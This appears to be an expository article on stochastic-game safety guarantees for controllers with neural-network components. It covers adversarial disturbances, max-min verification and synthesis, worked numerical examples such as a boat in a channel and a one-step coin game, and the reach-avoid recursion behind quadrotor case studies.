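# Safety guarantees for learning-enabled controllers against an adversary: the stochastic game approach

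## The model: a controller, an adversary and chance

A controller reads a machine's condition at regular intervals and issues a command, such as more thrust, less steering or a new target height. In a learning-enabled controller, at least one part, usually a neural network, is trained on data, and nobody has proved that part correct. Training does not supply a proof, and producing one afterwards is hard. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that deciding whether some permitted input can drive a network to a forbidden output is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. A tool that must always reach a definite answer may therefore face a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, report that GPU memory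 limits the size of network such tools can handle in practice. The organisers of the field's yearly competition, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem.

The machine faces random disturbances, like the jitter of a motor, as well as disturbances from other agents or from an environment whose behaviour nobody can describe with a probability distribution. The stochastic game approach models both in a single game that runs in discrete steps. At each step the controller and an adversary each make a move, and a random draw determines where the system goes next. The designer then asks how likely the system is to stay safe if the adversary makes the most damaging moves it can. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) observe in *Automata-Based Controller Synthesis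 for Stochastic Systems* that most earlier work on provably safe controllers for stochastic systems considered only control inputs and noise, not an adversary.

### The elements of the game

The game is a list of seven things, (X, U, W, X0, T, Y, h).

- X is the set of states. A state x holds everything about the system that bears on its next move, for instance a position and a velocity.
- U is the set of inputs open to the control player, or Player I, which wants the system to stay safe. A single input is u.
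- W is the set of inputs open to the adversary, or Player II, which the analysis assumes to want a violation. A single input is w.
- X0 is the part of X in which the system may start.
- T is the stochastic kernel. For each state x and each pair of inputs u and w it gives a probability distribution over the next state, so that T(Q | x, u, w) is the probability that the next state falls in the set Q.
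- Y is the set of outputs, the quantities in which the designer states the safety requirement.
- h is the function that turns a state into an output, y = h(x).

The last two items let the designer write a requirement using only the relevant part of the state. For example, if the requirement for a drone concerns only its position, h keeps the position and drops the velocity, while the dynamics still use both.

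An engineer would more likely write the same system as an equation:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k), ς(k)), with y(k) = h(x(k)).

Here k counts the steps and the noise ς(k) is a sequence of independent random variables with the same distribution. The equation and the kernel describe the same dynamics, because for fixed x, u and w, the distribution of f(x, u, w, ς) is T(· | x, u, w). The equation shows more clearly that the next state depends only on the present state, the two inputs and a fresh random draw. A gust of wind that lasts for twenty steps is correlated from one step to the next, so ς cannot represent it. The designer has to add the wind speed to the state or treat the gust as part of the adversary's input.

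All the sets in the game are Borel sets, and the input sets U and W are also compact. The Borel assumption ensures that the probability of the next state lying in a set Q is always defined. Some subsets of the real line are so irregular that they have no consistent length and no probability under a Gaussian distribution. Borel sets avoid this problem because they are built from intervals by countably many unions, intersections and complements, and they include every set an engineer would write down.

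Compactness matters more in practice. For sets of numbers or vectors, it means closed and bounded. Bounding W matters most, since an adversary that could push with any force would make every guarantee worthless. U is bounded simply because motors have limits. A closed set includes its limits, so there is a worst push, whereas in an open interval pushes would get worse and worse without reaching a worst one. If the probabilities also vary continuously with the inputs, a best u and a worst w exist, and the designer can write max and min. Compactness also helps computation, because finitely many small cells can cover a compact set, and numerical methods that lay a grid over the inputs depend on that.

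### What to model as noise and what as the adversary

Noise and w both enter the equation as inputs that the control player does not choose. The designer decides which disturbances to model as noise and which as w, and the theory includes no check on that decision.

A disturbance belongs in the noise if its distribution is known or can be estimated from trials, and if its value at each step is independent of earlier values and of the controller's actions. It belongs with the adversary if the designer can justify a bound on it but not a distribution, or if it may react to the controller. *Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) follows a similar rule, with randomness in the game representing noise and the adversarial player representing disturbances.

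Their test system shows the split on real hardware. A quadrotor hovers over a moving ground vehicle, and the game describes the position and velocity of one relative to the other. In the earlier paper on that system, *Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022) modelled the noise as Gaussian and took its scale from trials on the test-bed. The ground vehicle's acceleration is the adversary's input. They estimated no distribution for it and assumed only that it stays within 0.6 m/s² in either direction on each axis.

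Zhong and colleagues let the adversary respond to the controller's choice so that the guarantee holds however the adversary's inputs come about. In a remark on their definition, they note that Player II need not choose rationally in practice, so the model doesn't require the driver of the vehicle to want a crash. In the 2022 quadrotor simulations, the vehicle's accelerations were random because a worst-case strategy is hard to write in closed form. The proof covers those random choices and all others within the bound.

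If the noise is larger than the trials suggested, the computed probability is wrong, perhaps only slightly. But if the vehicle accelerates at 0.8 m/s², which is outside W, the theorem no longer applies. A cautious designer therefore widens W, though each widening lowers the probability that the controller can guarantee. Putting all the uncertainty into W is safe but often leaves a guarantee too weak to be useful. Treating it all as noise gives much higher probabilities, which hold only if the disturbances actually follow the assumed distribution.

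### The form of the guarantee

A policy for the control player maps the state to an input u, and may differ from step to step. A strategy for the adversary maps the state and the chosen u to an input w, which reflects the assumption that the adversary sees the current control input before it moves. Once a policy, a strategy and a starting state are in place, nothing but chance remains, and the probability of any event is a definite number. The guarantee has three ingredients: a safety requirement, a horizon H, which is the number of steps over which the requirement must hold, and eta, the largest tolerable probability of a violation. It reads:

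for every starting state in X0 and every adversary strategy, P(violation within H steps) ≤ eta.

The order of the quantifiers is important because it requires a single policy to meet the bound against each adversary strategy separately. Eta is a probability over the noise alone. It does not include an estimate of how likely the adversary is to attack, so a designer's belief that attacks are rare does not improve the bound.

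This makes the guarantee different from a statistical one. A test engineer can run a controller thousands of times and use the results to bound its failure rate. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that such a bound concerns a distribution of trajectories and need not account for the worst case. If the engineer chose the adversary's inputs at random, the bound covers an adversary that behaves at random.

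The simplest safety requirement is that the output never leave some fixed set. The framework also allows more complex requirements, as long as every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. A deterministic finite automaton reads the sequence of output labels and accepts exactly when the requirement has been broken, so "violation" in the inequality above means that the automaton has accepted. The same inequality therefore covers rules such as "after entering the inner zone, stay near it for two steps".

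The meaning of eta varies, even within one research group. In the 2022 paper, eta is the tolerable probability of violation, as above. In the 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues use it for the lowest acceptable probability of satisfying the requirement, so their eta of 0.99 corresponds to 0.01 under the 2022 definition.

### Checking a given controller, or computing one

The model can be used for verification, which assesses how safe a given controller is, and for synthesis, which finds a controller. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, a survey by Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), describes the stochastic versions of these problems, in which verification computes the probability that a system satisfies a property and synthesis designs a controller that, for example, makes this probability as large as possible. When the system includes an adversary, both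 problems also require minimising over the adversary's strategies.

Verification: min over adversary strategies of P(safe for H steps).

Synthesis: max over policies of [ min over adversary strategies of P(safe for H steps) ].

In verification only the adversary optimises, so the game becomes a one-player problem. In synthesis both sides choose, and the result is the max-min safety probability, the highest probability of staying safe that the control player can guarantee whatever the adversary does. No controller that acts on the state can be verified to a higher safety probability. This also limits the values of eta that the designer can achieve. If the max-min safety probability is 0.95, no policy achieves an eta of 0.01, and the designer needs a stronger motor, less noise, a shorter horizon or a larger eta. In principle, a backward recursion from the last step to the first computes the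 safety probability in both problems.

When the fixed controller is a neural network, both the network and the feedback loop make verification difficult. The network's command changes the state, which becomes the network's next input, and this repeats for H steps. One established method computes a set containing every state the system could reach and checks that it doesn't overlap the unsafe region. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, the central difficulty is propagating that set through the network's nonlinearities.

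Recent complexity results show how much the difficulty of verification depends on the number of steps. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied networks whose output is repeatedly fed back in as input. The networks are only four neurons wide and use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. The problem is to decide whether any starting point in one region ever reaches another region. If there is a time limit written in unary, with one mark per step, the problem is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, where a few digits can stand for an enormous number of steps, the problem is complete for the much harder class NEXP. With no limit it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case correctly. These results concern the worst case, and the proofs rely on networks built to imitate arbitrary computer programs.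 A network trained to hold a drone level may be far easier to verify, and the systems studied contain neither noise nor an adversary. Still, the results show that making the network narrower does not make verification tractable in general, and they give one more reason to fix a finite H.

Tools are still improving. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues described exact methods as typically limited to simple networks with a few layers of a few hundred neurons each, whereas the 2026 competition reported by Ladner and colleagues included tasks for VGG-16, a large image classifier. Such tasks typically cover a single pass through the network for inputs near a given one, which is far less than the hundreds of passes in a feedback loop. Feedback loops have a separate, smaller friendly competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that four tools worked on 12 benchmarks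 in its 2026 round.

Synthesis searches for a safe policy in terms of the state, the inputs and the kernel, without using the weights of any trained network. Zhong and colleagues can therefore give a safety guarantee for a system that contains a neural network without verifying the network. They synthesise a policy of proven safety as a fallback, and a supervisor checks the network's commands at run time. However, the designer must have a model of the system good enough to compute with, and the computation becomes harder as the system gets larger. Lavaei and colleagues note that for grid-based methods, the computation required grows exponentially with the dimension of the states and inputs.

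### Where the learned component sits

A learned component can occupy three places in this picture, and each puts pressure on a different part of the definition.

The first is the controller. A network may issue the commands u directly or act as a planner that gives targets to a lower-level conventional controller. The game is modelled the same way in both cases because it depends only on the input that reaches the system.

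A network may also estimate the state from camera images. The basic game then no longer fits, because its policies act on the true state; Zhong and colleagues assume that the full state is available. If the estimate is wrong, the controller may choose an action that suits the estimated state but not the true one. A single network can also map raw sensor readings directly to motor commands, leaving no intermediate estimate to check.

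Finally, the model of the system, f or T, may have been learned from data. Every probability in the guarantee then refers to the learned model, so the designer must also account for the difference between the model and the machine. If the designer can bound this difference, it can be included in W, where the adversary controls it. Obtaining such a bound from data is a separate problem, and Lavaei and colleagues list formal analysis through learning and data-driven approaches among the open problems.

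### An example in one dimension

Let the state be a single number, say the distance of a boat from the middle of a channel whose banks lie at -1 and 1. The system is

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k) + noise,

with u in [-1, 1], w in [-0.2, 0.2] and Gaussian noise of mean zero and standard deviation 0.4. The state is safe while it lies in [-1, 1]. In the terms of the definition, X is the real line, U and W are the two intervals, X0 is [-1, 1], the output is the state itself, and T(· | x, u, w) is the Gaussian distribution with mean x + u + w and standard deviation 0.4.

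In a single step, the two players together set the mean of the next state, and Gaussian noise spreads the state around that mean. The next state is most likely to land in [-1, 1] when the mean is 0, and becomes less likely to as the mean moves away from 0. The control player therefore wants the mean at 0, and the adversary wants it far from 0. If the control player sets x + u to some value m, the adversary pushes the mean outwards, to a distance of |m| + 0.2 from 0. The control player minimizes this distance by choosing u = -x, which makes m = 0. This input is always available because a safe x lies in [-1, 1]. The worst w is then 0.2 or -0.2, which are equally bad by symmetry.

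With w = 0.2, the next state is 0.2 plus noise. The state stays safe if the noise is between -1.2 and 0.8, or between -3 and 2 standard deviations. For normally distributed noise, the probability of this is 0.9772 - 0.0013, or about 0.976.

The ten-step probability follows by backward induction. Suppose that, from every safe state, p is the highest probability of n further safe steps that the control player can guarantee. If one step is added at the start, all the safe states it can lead to are equally good, so both players care only about whether that step lands safely. This is the one-step problem already solved, so the probability for n + 1 steps is 0.976 times p. For ten steps, the probability is 0.976 to the tenth power, or about 0.78, from any safe starting state.

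Without an adversary, w = 0 throughout, and the noise can deviate by up to 2.5 standard deviations in either direction before safety fails. One step is safe with probability 0.988, and ten steps with probability 0.88. A designer might also model the current in the channel as random, with w drawn independently and uniformly from [-0.2, 0.2] at each step. The probabilities of staying safe are then between those with an adversary and those with w = 0.

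| Treatment of w | One step safe | Ten steps safe |
|---|---|---|
| Absent (w = 0) | 0.988 | 0.88 |
| Random, uniform on [-0.2, 0.2] | 0.984 | 0.85 |
| Adversary on [-0.2, 0.2] | 0.976 | 0.78 |

Against u = -x, a steady current of 0.2 in one direction does as much damage as any strategy, so it is enough to produce the result in the last row. A designer who modelled the current as random would promise a ten-step probability of 0.85, but the probability in a channel with this steady current would be 0.78. The bound on w matters even more than whether the current is treated as random or adversarial. If the current can reach 0.4, the ten-step probability under the same control drops to about 0.50.

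Ten steps are possible with an eta of 0.22 but not with 0.2. An eta of 0.05 allows two steps against the adversary and four without it. An eta of 0.01 cannot be met even for a single step, which fails with probability 0.024. Because Gaussian noise has no upper limit, every step carries some risk, and a violation becomes nearly certain over a long enough horizon. After 100 steps, the probability of having stayed safe is below 0.09. Real applications require much stronger guarantees. In their quadrotor simulations, Zhong and colleagues required an eta of 0.01 over 600 steps, which, spread evenly, allows a failure probability of about 1.7 in 100,000 per step. The boat could meet that target if its noise had a standard deviation of about 0.19, a little less than half its current value.

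The example so far has dealt with synthesis. For verification, suppose that training has produced a controller that corrects only half the error, u = -x/2. From the middle of the channel, its probability of staying safe for one step is 0.976, the same as under the best policy. From x = 1, it moves the boat to 0.5, the adversary pushes it to 0.7, and the step is safe with probability 0.773. Because the probability of staying safe now varies widely between safe states, the ten-step probability is no longer a simple power of the one-step probability, and we need the full backward recursion over all states to compute it.

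Suppose instead that the network imitates u = -x with an error of at most 0.1 at every safe state. The error adds to the adversary's push, and together they can move the mean by at most 0.3. One step is then safe with probability at least 0.959, and ten steps with probability at least 0.66. The same figures hold if 0.1 bounds the error of a learned sensor or a learned model, because in this system each of those errors also shifts the next state by at most 0.1. The calculation is short in all three cases, but someone must still prove the 0.1 bound for the trained component.

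## Who moves first, and what the adversary knows

In the boat example, the controller set its course and the current then pushed in whichever direction was worse. That order of moves is an assumption the designer makes for every guarantee of this kind. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2012) write it out as an algorithm in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*. At the start of step k, both players measure the state x(k). The control player chooses u(k) from the state alone, and the adversary then chooses w(k) from the state and u(k). After both have chosen, x(k+1) is drawn at random from the kernel.

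The controller commits to a move first, and the adversary replies knowing what it is. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the controller as leader and the adversary as follower. Control engineers describe the adversary's advantage as asymmetric information.

Other papers use the terms "asymmetric information" and "Stackelberg game" for different situations. In *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019), each player may hold private information, for instance about the state. In the game here, both players see the whole state, and the adversary's only extra knowledge is the controller's current input u. *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* (2018) also uses a Stackelberg game with the controller as leader, but its follower observes a policy that may be random. The follower then knows the probability of each input, but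 not which one the controller has drawn. A very small game shows that this difference matters.

### A game with one step

Suppose the game lasts one step and the inputs u and w are each 0 or 1. The system stays safe with probability 0.9 if the inputs differ and 0.5 if they match, so the control player wants them to differ and the adversary wants them to match.

If the control player moves first, the adversary sees u and copies it, and the system is safe with probability 0.5. If the adversary moves first, the control player picks the other number, which raises the probability to 0.9.

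When both players move at once, neither can react to the other. If the control player uses a fixed u, an adversary that guesses it brings the probability of safety down to 0.5. The control player does better by choosing u with a fair coin. The inputs then match half the time whatever w is, so the system is safe with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.7. No other odds guarantee more, because if the control player chooses u = 0 with probability p, the probability of safety is 0.9 - 0.4p against w = 0 and 0.5 + 0.4p against w = 1, and the smaller of the two is largest at p = ½. The adversary can also keep the probability from exceeding 0.7 by choosing w with a fair coin.

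In symbols, with P(safe) depending on u and w:

max over u of [ min over w of P(safe) ] = 0.5

min over w of [ max over u of P(safe) ] = 0.9

The outer operator belongs to the player who moves first. The max-min value is at most the min-max value, since a player loses nothing by learning the other's move before making its own, and the value with simultaneous moves lies between the two. The max-min value is therefore a guarantee that holds under all three orders of play. The figure of 0.7 holds only if the adversary can't see the outcome of the coin toss before moving.

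In a longer game the same pair of operators appears at every step. Let V_n(x) be the highest probability of n further safe steps that the control player can secure from x, with V_n(x) = 0 if x is unsafe. For a safe x,

V_(n+1)(x) = max over u of [ min over w of E[V_n(next state)] ],

where E is the average over the noise. Swapping max and min in this line would give the controller advance knowledge of the adversary's input at each of the H steps.

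### Why a coin flip does not help

Once the adversary can see u, its strategy is a rule that assigns a w to each u. The small game has four such rules, and the table gives the probability of staying safe against each.

| Adversary's rule | Control plays u = 0 | Control plays u = 1 | Control flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always w = 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Always w = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Copy u | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
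| Play the opposite of u | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An adversary that cannot see u can only use the two "always" rules or mix them, and choosing u by coin flip guarantees 0.7 against any of these. An adversary that sees u can use the rule "copy u", which removes this gain because the adversary acts after the coin flip.

The same happens in larger games. The adversary answers each u that a randomised policy might draw with the worst reply to that u, so the policy achieves a weighted average of those worst cases. That average can't be better than the best of them, so the control player does at least as well by always playing the u whose worst case is best. The adversary gains nothing by randomising either, for the same reason. Deterministic policies are therefore enough, provided that a best u and a worst w exist and vary with the state in a way that keeps the probabilities well defined. Ding and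 colleagues prove that these requirements hold under compactness and continuity conditions. Zhong and colleagues (2021) define policies to allow random draws by both players, but then restrict themselves to deterministic policies.

The control player also doesn't need to remember earlier steps, because two histories that end in the same x leave the same game to play. When the safety requirement extends over several steps, the designer adds the state of the automaton to x, and the same argument applies.

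If the policy is a fixed function of the state, an attacker who has a copy of the software and can measure the state can work out u without a sensor on the motors. In the small game, a control player that always plays u = 0 gets 0.5 against an opponent who knows this, whether or not the opponent watches the move. So when the controller does not randomise, assuming that the adversary sees u adds nothing to what a well-informed opponent would already know. The assumption takes away the control player's ability to keep a random draw secret until the step is over.

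### Adversaries inside the guarantee

The guarantee holds for every rule that turns x and u into an input in W, and most of those rules are poor choices for an adversary. An adversary that follows "always w = 1" ignores the controller, and one that follows "play the opposite of u" helps it by mistake. If the adversary picks among rules at random, the probability of staying safe is an average of the probabilities under those rules, so it cannot be lower than the worst of them. An ignorant or irrational adversary therefore cannot push the probability of staying safe below the guaranteed value.

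The theorem of Zhong and colleagues also covers adversaries with any internal memory, whose choices may depend on more than the current x and u. Such an adversary might watch the controller for fifty steps and use what it learns to attack. Suppose the system is in a safe state x with n + 1 steps to go, and the control player plays the u that attains the maximum in the recursion. For every w in W, the average of V_n over the next state is at least V_(n+1)(x). The history may influence which w the adversary picks, but it does not change the distribution of the next state once x, u and w are fixed, so the inequality holds whatever happened earlier. Applying it at each step to the end of the horizon gives the full guarantee.

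In *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues (2011) state that if the controller keeps to the max-min policy and the adversary departs from its worst-case strategy, the probability of success is at least the computed value. The probability is at most that value if the controller departs from its policy while the adversary plays its worst-case strategy.

Simulations with a random opponent are consistent with this, but they test it only weakly. In four cases, three of them on a quadrotor, Zhong and colleagues drew the opponent's input w uniformly at random and ran 100,000 realisations of the noise for each. The guaranteed lower bounds on the probability of success ranged from 94.77% to 99.90%, and 100% of the runs met the requirement. The gap arises partly because the opponent was random rather than hostile, and partly because the computed bounds are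 conservative. We can't tell from these runs how much each contributes, because none of them used the opponent's worst-case strategy.

After each step, the controller in those runs updates its internal state using the w that the adversary has just played, so it needs a measurement or reconstruction of the ground vehicle's acceleration.

### Adversaries outside the guarantee

The model does not cover an adversary that sees the noise before acting. Suppose the noise is +1 or -1 with equal chance, the adversary chooses w to be +1 or -1, and the outcome is unsafe when their sum is 2 or -2. If the adversary chooses w without seeing the noise, it matches the noise half the time, and the risk is ½. If it sees the noise first, it can match it every time, and the risk is 1. The model gives a risk of ½ because the noise is drawn last in Ding and colleagues' algorithm.

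The same effect is less extreme for the boat. If the adversary could see the noise before pushing in the same direction, the boat under u = -x would stay in the channel only when the noise was within 0.8 (two standard deviations) of zero. The probability of staying in the channel for one step would be 0.954, compared with 0.976 when the adversary pushes without seeing the noise. Over ten steps, the probability of safety would fall from 0.78 to 0.63.

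The danger is greatest when steps are long, because a gust can strike early in a step and the other vehicle can respond to its effect before the controller samples again. The designer can shorten the step, or move the part of the noise that the adversary might observe into w, as if the adversary chose it. The second remedy is sound because choosing the noise gives the adversary more power than seeing it, but it requires a bound on the noise and gives a weaker guarantee.

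The guarantee also excludes inputs outside W. W limits the size of inputs, and the equation for the next state usually also assumes that w stays constant during a step. A driver who brakes and then accelerates within one step may stay within the acceleration limit and still produce a motion that no constant w reproduces. To cover this manoeuvre, the designer would need a larger set of inputs.

Finally, the guarantee can fail because the designer's kernel is wrong. If the standard deviation of the boat's noise is 0.5 and the designer used 0.4, the same policy against the same current gives a ten-step probability of about 0.52 instead of the guaranteed 0.78. The probability falls even if the adversary learns nothing new, and no strategy in the calculation represents the error. Some later methods let the adversary choose the noise distribution, within limits.

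### From Shapley to control engineering

In most of the theory of stochastic games, the players move simultaneously. The field began with Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), whose model Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes as the first general dynamic model of a game. The basic model has finitely many states and actions. Both players see the state, choose at the same time and learn each other's choice afterwards.

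Shapley proved that such a game has a value when later payoffs count for less than earlier ones, and that both sides have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) describes these strategies as assigning a probability distribution over actions to each state. The one-step game above shows why randomisation is needed, since with simultaneous moves no fixed u secures more than 0.5, although the value is 0.7. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved that a value also exists without discounting. *Nonstationary Stochastic Games* (1984) treats payoffs that may depend on the entire history. Its players also use randomised strategies, and their choices are announced only after both have chosen.

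Other work studies turn-based games, in which each state belongs to one player and only that player chooses there. According to *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, researchers began to study these games in the 1980s and 1990s. The controller-first game becomes turn-based if we split each step in two, so that the control player moves from x to an intermediate position (x, u) and the adversary moves from there. In turn-based games, players often don't need to randomise. *On Zero-Sum Two Person Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2023) credits Liggett and Lippman with proving that, when the payoff is a long-run average, both players have optimal deterministic strategies that depend only on the current state.

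*Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games* (Breton, Alj and Haurie, 1988) studied games in which a leader moves before a follower at every stage, and showed that the solution in the zero-sum case is a max-min. The control literature draws on that paper for its deterministic policies. When Kamgarpour and colleagues brought the approach to systems with continuous states, they found the older theorems hard to apply because the results for general payoffs mainly concerned randomised policies and players with equal information. They wanted deterministic policies for practical implementation and robustness.

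### Is the assumption too cautious?

The main argument for the assumption is that it leaves the designer less to prove. The designer does not have to show that the attacker reacts slowly, lacks access to the command line or has never read the source code. A guarantee that depends on secret random choices needs a random source that the adversary cannot predict and a channel that it cannot listen to, and the safety argument has to justify both.

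A deterministic policy is also easier to handle. In the air traffic example of Ding and colleagues, a computer works out the policy in advance and the aircraft looks up its manoeuvre in a table. The same state always produces the same command, so an engineer can replay a failure or inspect a single entry. A randomised policy is harder to compute, though running one takes little extra work. With simultaneous moves, the designer has to solve a small matrix game at each state and each step, usually by linear programming, whereas the controller-first model only requires comparing numbers. Some of the games in which a neural network is the sensor have simultaneous moves, so they require this extra computation.

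Restricting the controller to deterministic policies can make the guarantee much too low. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that such policies come "at the cost of conservativeness". In the one-step game the restriction lowers the guarantee by 0.2, and a designer who needed 0.6 would reject a system that a coin flip could make acceptable, provided the adversary can't see the result of the flip.

How much a designer loses depends on the system, however, and in the boat example the loss is zero. Suppose the adversary sets the current to 0.2 or -0.2 with equal probability, without seeing u. The controller's best reply is still u = -x, because steering off centre to counter one push reduces the probability of safety under the other push by more than it increases it under the first. One step is again safe with probability 0.976, so seeing u gives the adversary no advantage.

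A small example by Ding and colleagues behaves similarly. At each step, a number v is halved, and then the controller, the adversary and uniform noise each add a value between -1 and 1. The controller wants to bring v within ¼ of zero. From v = 1, its max-min probability of doing so in one step is ⅛. An adversary that flips a coin between -1 and 1 without seeing the controller's input u limits it to the same ⅛. If the controller could see the adversary's input first, its probability would be ¼. In both systems, the controller's best input is a compromise between extremes, and the controller has no reason to hide it.

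Hiding its move helps the control player more when it has to dodge. In the air traffic example, each aircraft can fly straight, turn left or turn right, and it keeps to that choice for 15 seconds. The model allows the other pilot to see the control player's choice before choosing the most dangerous reply for the same 15 seconds. At some relative positions, a left turn and a right turn are equally good for the control player. An unpredictable turn might help at these positions against a pilot who cannot react at once, though Ding and colleagues do not calculate how much.

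Shorter steps reduce what the adversary can do in one step with its knowledge of the controller's command. In the 2021 quadrotor model, a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so it is unrealistic to assume that a human driver could see the command and respond in time. But the assumption probably makes the guarantee only slightly more conservative, because in one step the vehicle's full acceleration of 0.6 m/s² changes the relative position by less than a millimetre and the relative velocity by 0.03 m/s.

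Ding and colleagues suggest other information patterns to reduce the conservatism, and note that these generally require randomised policies. *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* describes one intermediate model for human adversaries. A parameter α represents how little the adversary trusts its observations of the control policy. At α = 1, the adversary treats all the controller's inputs as equally likely. Such a model can support a stronger guarantee than the worst case does, but it requires estimating α for an adversary who may be pretending to be less well informed.

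## A quadrotor hovering over a moving vehicle

The controller-first game rests on a theorem by Kamgarpour, Ding, Summers, Abate, Lygeros and Tomlin. They presented it at a conference in 2011 (Kamgarpour et al.) and published it with a complete proof in a journal in 2013 (Ding et al.). It shows that computing backwards from the last step gives the max-min probability, and that some policy attains it. The two papers apply the theorem to a quadrotor that must hover above a moving ground vehicle and to an aircraft that must keep its distance from another.

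### Safety against noise alone

The game adds an adversary to an earlier problem. In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008) asked how a controller can maximise the probability of staying in a safe set when only noise disturbs the system. Their systems are hybrid, meaning the state has a discrete part, called the mode, and a continuous part. In a heating system, the mode indicates which heater is on, and the continuous part is the temperature of each room.

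Let 1_S(x) be 1 if x lies in the safe set S and 0 otherwise. Multiply these numbers along a run:

1_S(x(0)) · 1_S(x(1)) · … · 1_S(x(H)).

The product is 1 if every state was safe, and a single unsafe state makes it 0. Its average over the noise is therefore the probability of staying safe. Abate and colleagues compute the best achievable average backwards. With no steps to go, the value of x is V_0(x) = 1_S(x), and each further step gives

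V_(n+1)(x) = 1_S(x) · sup over u of E[V_n(next state)].

Here sup, the least upper bound, replaces max because a best input may not exist. A best input always exists if the controller has only finitely many inputs.

In the example, two rooms should stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours while the outside temperature is 6 °C. The system can heat only one room at a time, and the controller issues a command every ten minutes. A command to switch modes works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1 and selects the wrong mode with probability 0.1. Even so, the best policy keeps both rooms in range with probability at least 0.97 if their temperatures start in a central region. The best command for given temperatures hardly changes over the ten hours, except in the last few steps, so a single fixed table of commands is nearly optimal.

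### Reaching a target on the way

A quadrotor that merely avoids its limits does not do its job, because it also has to get to the vehicle. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, had already treated this reach-avoid problem for a single player. The system must enter a target set K within the horizon and stay inside a larger safe set S until it does. Write S∖K for the states that are safe but not yet in the target. The payoff of a run is then

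1_K(x(0)) + 1_(S∖K)(x(0)) · 1_K(x(1)) + 1_(S∖K)(x(0)) · 1_(S∖K)(x(1)) · 1_K(x(2)) + …

Of these terms, only the one for the step at which the system first enters K can be 1. If the system leaves S first or never reaches K, they are all 0.

When Kamgarpour and colleagues added an adversary to this problem, existing theorems did not fit, partly because they wanted deterministic policies. Most results for stochastic games also assume a payoff that adds up a separate cost for each step, whereas this payoff is a sum of products. In addition, some earlier theorems required the dynamics to vary continuously with the state, but the dynamics of a hybrid system can change abruptly at a boundary, for instance when a thermostat switches.

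The standard way to avoid the products is to add a flag to the state that records whether the run has already succeeded or failed, and to assign a single reward at the end according to the flag. But the flag changes when the state crosses the edge of K or S, which puts a jump in the dynamics, so the designer needs a theorem that allows jumps with or without the flag.

### The recursion

Their solution is an operator, called B in what follows, that turns one function of the state into another. If J(x) is the value of the game with n steps to go, then BJ is the value with n + 1 steps to go:

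(BJ)(x) = 1_K(x) + 1_(S∖K)(x) · sup over u of [ inf over w of E[J(next state)] ].

A state in the target has value 1, because the system has already succeeded, and a state outside S has value 0. In every other state, the players move as in the earlier recursion for staying safe.

By the theorem, applying B to 1_K once for each of the H steps gives the max-min reach-avoid probability from every starting state. Some policy attains this probability, and the adversary has a worst-case strategy. To find the policy, the computer records, at each state and step, the u that gives the highest reach-avoid probability against the adversary's best reply.

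Ding and colleagues work out one step of a small example by hand. Besides the halving rule described earlier, the example has a mode in which the number v doubles at each step before the controller, the adversary and uniform noise each add something between -1 and 1. The target is |v| ≤ ¼, and v is safe up to |v| = 2. Up to |v| = ½, the controller can cancel the doubled value exactly by choosing u = -2v. The adversary then pushes by 1, so the noise spreads the next value evenly over an interval of length 2 that begins at zero. A quarter of a unit of that interval lies in the target, so the probability of reaching it in one step is ⅛. Beyond |v| = ½, the controller can't fully cancel the doubled value, and the probability falls as ⅝ - |v| until it reaches zero at |v| = ⅝, although such states are still safe.

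At |v| = ¼ the value drops from 1 to ⅛, because a system that starts just inside the target has already succeeded, even if the next step takes it outside. A second step raises the probability of success very little. If the system always stays in the doubling mode, applying B again gives a two-step probability of about 0.145 from v = 0.4, compared with 0.125 for one step.

### Why a best policy exists

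The proof first fixes a policy for one player and a strategy for the other. The reach-avoid probability then follows a backward recursion like the one for B, but without the sup and inf. The argument is almost the same as for a single player.

The harder part is to show that B can be applied repeatedly. For each state x, the average E[J(next state)] has to vary continuously with u and w. Compactness then ensures that a worst w and a best u exist. But a policy must specify an input at infinitely many states, and some choices could leave probabilities undefined. A selection theorem that Brown and Purves published in 1973 rules this out by guaranteeing a Borel-measurable choice of best and worst inputs. The theorem also ensures that BJ is Borel-measurable, so B can be applied to it again.

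Finally, two inductions backwards from the last step prove the two bounds mentioned earlier, one for each player's best rule. Both bounds equal the computed value, so that value is the max-min probability and both players have rules that attain it.

### Continuous in the inputs, not in the state

Beyond compactness, the theorem assumes only that, for every state x and every Borel set Q, the probability T(Q | x, u, w) varies continuously with u and w. It need not vary continuously with x, so the model can include a thermostat that switches at exactly 20 °C or a vehicle that behaves differently on either side of a kerb.

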